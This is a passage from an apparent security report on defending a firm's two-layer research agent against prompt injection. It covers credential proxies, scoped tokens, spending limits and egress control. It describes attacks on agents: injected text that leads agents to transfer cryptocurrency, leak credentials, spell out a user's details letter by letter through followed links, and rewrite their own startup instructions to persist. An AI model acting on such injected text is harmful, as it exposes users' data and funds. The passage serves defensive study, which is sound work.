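The experiments with these designs used benchmarks, so they give little idea of how the restrictions feel in daily use. Microsoft has published the code for FIDES with a tutorial, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have released multi-CaMeL. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues described OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as relying on human confirmation for consequential actions. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the main agent still reads what its sub-agents return. A firm that builds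 its two layers from such tools should assume that reports arrive unrestricted unless it restricts them itself.

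## What a hijacked remote layer can still do

The tactical layer can itself hold things worth stealing, contrary to premise 4 of the containment argument. Suppose the construction firm has kept the €4.2 million price out of every brief and restricted every report. Its tactical layer still has a login for a paid database of public contracts, a mailbox for writing to suppliers, a payment card and notes from earlier research. The layer meets all three of Willison's conditions by itself, because it can read these assets, it reads strangers' web pages and it can send data out. Moving the private folder to another machine does not protect them.

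### Theft and misuse

An attacker can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, or get the agent to use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists these as separate threats. A stolen mailbox password works from any computer until someone changes it, and checks on the agent can't prevent that. Misuse through the agent lasts only as long as the attacker can influence the agent, but it works even if the attacker never sees the password.

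Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails and leak credentials.

Misuse is the confused deputy problem, named after an incident at a company that rented out time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write files in its own directory to record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for some optional output and named the billing file as the place to put it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the records, though the user never had permission to change them.

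In May 2026, an attacker used the same kind of weakness to take money. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a message in Morse code on X led two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and made the transfer. Nobody stole the wallet's private key. A page in a search result could carry the same request as the post on X.

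The service that receives the agent's request can do little about this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had allowed only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

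### A proxy that adds the key

The usual protection against theft is a credential proxy, a program that holds the keys and relays the agent's requests. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes one designed for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company:

1. The agent sends its request, without a key, to the proxy.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made.
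3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key and forwards it to the service.
4. The proxy returns the service's answer to the agent.

The company had found 12 keys in a settings file on one agent's machine and, on another machine, a credentials file that any program could read. With the proxy, the agent's part of the system contains no keys, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot copy the keys. Maiti reports 90 days of improvements but describes the proxy version as the current migration target. Before that version, machines still stored keys in local files, so the 90 days are better evidence that the company needed a proxy than that the proxy works.

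In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's working product. They ran code in the agent's sandbox and looked for the key in its settings, its files and the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to outside sites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the secure result. The key never appeared, and a genuine request to GitHub, the code-hosting service, succeeded. They did not test redirects, in which a site sends a request on to another address, or an attack on the approved service itself.

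Kenney and colleagues also scored several risks with and without the proxy, multiplying likelihood by impact for a maximum of 25. The risk from a key that someone pastes into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The second risk fell less because the proxy hides the key but still lets the agent use its permissions, for example to delete files. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

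An injected instruction could therefore make the firm's tactical layer read every message in its mailbox or write to the roofing supplier to cancel an order, and the proxy would add a valid key to each request. The attacker might also get a key, because many services let account holders create new ones, and a proxy that forwards such a request returns the new key in the response. The firm has to block requests for new keys explicitly.

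### Narrower and shorter permissions

Narrowing a credential's permissions limits what an attacker can gain by misusing it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent had a single token, a string that works like a password, which gave it access to every repository the user could reach. With a token limited to the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones or published their contents.

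Such broad, long-lasting credentials are common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 programs that connect agents to outside services. Of these programs, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of issuing limited tokens.

A short token lifetime helps mainly against theft. If a token expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it. Ganesan's design would also tie each token to a secret key that cannot leave the machine's security hardware, so a copied token would be useless on another machine. A person would sign a list of permitted services and actions with an expiry date, and would approve each risky action on a phone. Nobody has built the full system yet. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who controls what the agent reads could still misuse the services on the list, and a hijacked agent can keep requesting fresh tokens until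 the list expires.

Hardy's remedy was to replace general permissions with capabilities, each of which identifies one thing and grants access to it. The compiler would have had a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have had to supply one for the output file. The user had none for the billing file, so the request would have failed. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies this to agents. A local broker keeps the keys and gives the model non-transferable permission for specific actions.

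Capabilities solve less of the problem for agents than for compilers. Lan and colleagues point out that the original confusion was about whom the program was serving, while an agent can be wrong about what its user intended. If the tactical layer has a capability to email the roofing supplier, a planted instruction can still lead it to send the wrong email.

Checking each action can catch some of this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the code of three widely used agent toolkits (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's). By default, all three control which tools an agent may use, but none checks whether the operator has authorised the particular amount or payee. Unless the developer adds such a check, an agent allowed to issue refunds can send one to an attacker's account.

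Mellafe Zuvic's check, ScopeGate, compares each call with a list of permitted accounts and a maximum amount, and blocks any call that fails the comparison or causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. An early version rejected only amounts greater than the maximum, so it let through a special value meaning "not a number", which is never greater than anything.

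The list must come from the operator, never from a model, because an injection that can change the payee could also change a list supplied by a model. Even if the list is correct, an injected instruction can still trigger a payment that the list permits but nobody owes.

These checks matter more if the firm runs its tactical layer on a cheap model. In a related test, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cost-optimised models attempted the attacker's action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models.

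### Spending limits and separate accounts

When Zscaler tested the $3 licence scam it had found on the open web, its agent had no spending limit, so the test could not show how much a limit would help. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker says he suspects the attackers kept charges between $1 and $5 to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. Zscaler traced the scam to ten code repositories linked to similar sites, some of which asked for payment to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

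A limit on each payment therefore doesn't limit the total. If the firm's card allows €5 at a time and has no other restriction, 200 payments of €3 would all go through and cost the firm €600. A monthly limit of €50 caps the loss at that amount each month, whatever the tactical layer reads. The firm can also restrict who gets paid, as Labenz does with a card that works at only one delivery service. Banker recommends that a person approve every financial transaction, which is practical for an agent that rarely buys anything.

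Metered services need a total limit too. An injected instruction can make the remote layer run thousands of searches on a paid database. This earns the attacker nothing, but the firm has to pay for the searches.

Separate accounts limit what the remote layer can reach. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Anthropic follows a similar principle in Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in Slack channels. Claude acts there through its own service accounts, so administrators can see what it did and revoke its access without disrupting anyone's work. But anyone in a channel can ask Claude to use the accounts connected to it, so every member can get everything those accounts can read.

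The construction firm can give its tactical layer a new mailbox instead of access to an estimator's mailbox, which may contain years of correspondence and perhaps the €4.2 million price. An attacker who hijacks the layer then finds only the layer's own messages there, but can still write to suppliers in the firm's name. A supplier who receives a cancellation from the firm's domain has little reason to doubt it.

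### Egress control in practice

The tactical layer cannot work from a short list of permitted sites, but the firm can still restrict its credentials more tightly than its browsing. In Claude Tag, an administrator can open the agent's sandbox to every public site, but Anthropic's proxy attaches a credential only to requests for the hosts named for it. The proxy also still blocks internal network addresses. This matters because, for example, a machine in Amazon's cloud can contact an internal address that returns information about the machine, which can include temporary credentials (simedw, 2026, *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*).

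With this arrangement, a hijacked remote layer cannot send its passwords to the attacker's server, but it can send anything in its context, including the briefs, the notes and whatever it has just read in its accounts.

Claude's page-fetching tool had a tighter restriction but still leaked data. Willison (2026) explains that the tool could open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, so the model could not compose an address with private data in it. An exception allowed the tool to open links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used this exception in an attack, which he published on 9 July 2026 according to dyb's *The Read-Only Lie*.

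Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop and claimed on it that AI assistants had to identify their user by following links, one letter at a time. When Claude visited, it drew on its memory of earlier chats and followed links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the server's log. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) notes that the user saw only a harmless summary of the coffee shop.

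Leaking a ten-letter surname takes ten page requests, at one letter per link. Tencent set up a version that targets keys for outside services, with a link for each of 37 characters. A 40-character key made of those characters would take 40 requests, which is not many for an agent that researches all day.

Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. It stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. This closed the route but made research harder, because the useful page is often one link away. dyb objects that any tool that fetches pages can still carry data out.

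Companies, as well as criminals and researchers, may try to collect information from agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that the company had been sending agents prompts to obtain local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them. A tactical layer that complied with such a prompt could hand over its briefs.

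Lists of permitted sites have another weakness, which is that an attacker can have an account on a permitted site. Willison collected several examples:

- In January 2026, researchers got Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own servers under the attacker's account. The agent had to be able to contact those servers in order to run.
- In the same month, researchers showed that the email program Superhuman could leak messages through a Google form, because it allowed images from Google's document service.
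- In November 2025, the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site that anyone can use to log incoming requests.

A proxy may also misidentify a request's destination. Anthropic warns that its sandbox software checks the host name supplied by the agent's program and, by default, does not inspect encrypted traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect this and can also check which account a request uses, but the firm would then have to trust that proxy with everything the tactical layer sends.

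### Infections that last

A hijack normally ends when the session's context does, but an attacker can try to make it persist into later sessions. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (February 2026), McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page they had prepared. Hidden text on the page led the agent to run a script, which added instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.

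By default, OpenClaw carries out the tasks in that file every 30 minutes. The new instructions were to check the researchers' server for further tasks. For one of these tasks, it sent the researchers every key and token the user had configured, which it kept in a plain text file. OpenClaw never asked for approval, and by default it did not run the commands in a sandbox. The demonstration shows what one successful injection could lead to, but McCauley and colleagues don't report how often the hidden text worked.

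If this happened to the firm's tactical layer, starting a new session for each brief would no longer isolate the briefs from one another. The infected layer could forward every new brief to the attacker for months.

McCauley and colleagues recommend a rule from operating systems, that a program should not be able to change its own instructions while it runs. The firm can store the tactical layer's standing instructions where the layer can read them but not change them. It can go further by running each task on a disposable machine, a fresh copy of a known system that it deletes afterwards, along with any altered files, hidden programs and scheduled jobs.

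This would also limit the damage if an attacker took over the whole machine. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that researchers took private chats from Meta's AI assistant and gained control of a cloud machine. The security firm NebuSec says the flaws are fixed.

Resetting the remote layer removes an injection only if the reset deletes every place the injected text was saved. Claude Tag gives each Slack thread its own sandbox and discards it when the thread goes quiet, but Anthropic says channel memory and transcripts are kept. Sessions in every channel of a workspace also read notes saved from its public channels. An attacker's text in such a note could therefore outlast the sandbox and reach sessions that never visited the hostile page. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack that chained flaws in Microsoft's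 Copilot and used long-term memory as a lasting backdoor.

The firm can delete the tactical layer's notes along with the machine, though the layer will then have to repeat some research. Changes to outside accounts are harder to undo. If a hijacked layer sets its mailbox to forward all new messages to the attacker, the forwarding continues after every reset. The proxy should refuse changes to account settings, and an administrator should check the accounts periodically. Within a single task, a hijacked layer can still do anything its permissions allow.

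### False findings

An attacker can also harm the firm by misleading it, without taking anything. Suppose the cheapest competitor intends to bid €4.7 million for the school, and accurate research would lead the firm to bid €4.6 million. But the trade directory lists an invented price of €4.4 million for a similar job by that competitor, so the firm bids €4.35 million. It wins the contract, as it would have anyway, but receives €250,000 less.

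If the invented price is €3.9 million, the firm may drop out because it thinks it cannot win, or it may bid less than €4.2 million, the lowest price at which the job is worthwhile. A rival gains either way. The rival doesn't need to know that €4.2 million figure, and no file leaves the laptop.

The directory may list a false price without containing any instruction. A tactical layer that copies that price accurately is working correctly, so no defence against injection applies. A hijacked layer can also invent a price that appears on no page, or leave out the four findings that contradict the price it reports.

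The best evidence on how models handle false pages comes from Zscaler's test of 26 models. In the second campaign Zscaler found, attackers had copied the site of DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and added hidden text calling the copy the authoritative site. Zscaler asked the models which sites they could trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake when the material they were given included the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the material included other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only source.

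A trustworthy reference evidently helps, but a false price is harder to recognise than a copied website. The copy can be compared with the real DeBank, while a competitor's private contract may have no public record to check the price against.

#### Independent sources

A rule that requires two sources with different owners is hard to enforce, because a page's description of itself doesn't prove who controls it. The fake DeBank site's metadata named the real company's domain as its publisher. The attacker behind the licence scam ran ten related sites under different names, so an invented price on one could be repeated on the other nine. Honest site owners can also mislead by copying a figure from the directory without checking it.

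#### Quotations with addresses

The firm can require the exact passage and page address for every price in a report. A program without a language model then fetches the page and looks for the passage, which catches prices the tactical layer invented. The program should run on a separate machine, because the laptop has no web access and a hijacked tactical layer could alter a check on its own machine.

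The program should check only text that a browser would display, since attackers often hide text from human readers. It also can't assume that every visitor receives the same page. Paul's coffee shop site, for example, showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. If a site gives the tactical layer one price and the program another, the program won't find the passage and will reject it. But the passage will match if the site shows both of them the same false price.

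Checking a report's quotations doesn't show what the report left out. To look for omissions, the firm can repeat the research on a fresh machine with different searches and have software compare the two lists of prices. A price that appears in only one list is worth checking, but the comparison may miss an omission if both runs found the same planted page.

#### Human review

An employee who knows the local market would probably question a price of €3.9 million for a school that should cost €4.7 million, but may well accept €4.4 million. An attacker who knows the trade will choose a figure like that. Nothing in the report looks wrong, so the employee has to check the price against another source, perhaps by calling the school authority that awarded the earlier contract.

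Nobody has time to do this for every figure, but software can remove each source in turn and calculate how much the recommended bid would change, so the employee knows which call to make. If four competitors' prices lie between €4.7 million and €5 million and the directory's is €4.4 million, removing the directory changes the bid by €250,000, but removing most of the others barely changes it. This works less well if the attacker has planted the same price on several sites, because removing any one of them leaves the others in place.

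The firm also has to keep unverified prices out of its notes. Otherwise, if an employee misses an invented price in one bid, the agent could treat it as a known price in the next. Zscaler warns that a false page can contaminate the stored material an agent uses later.
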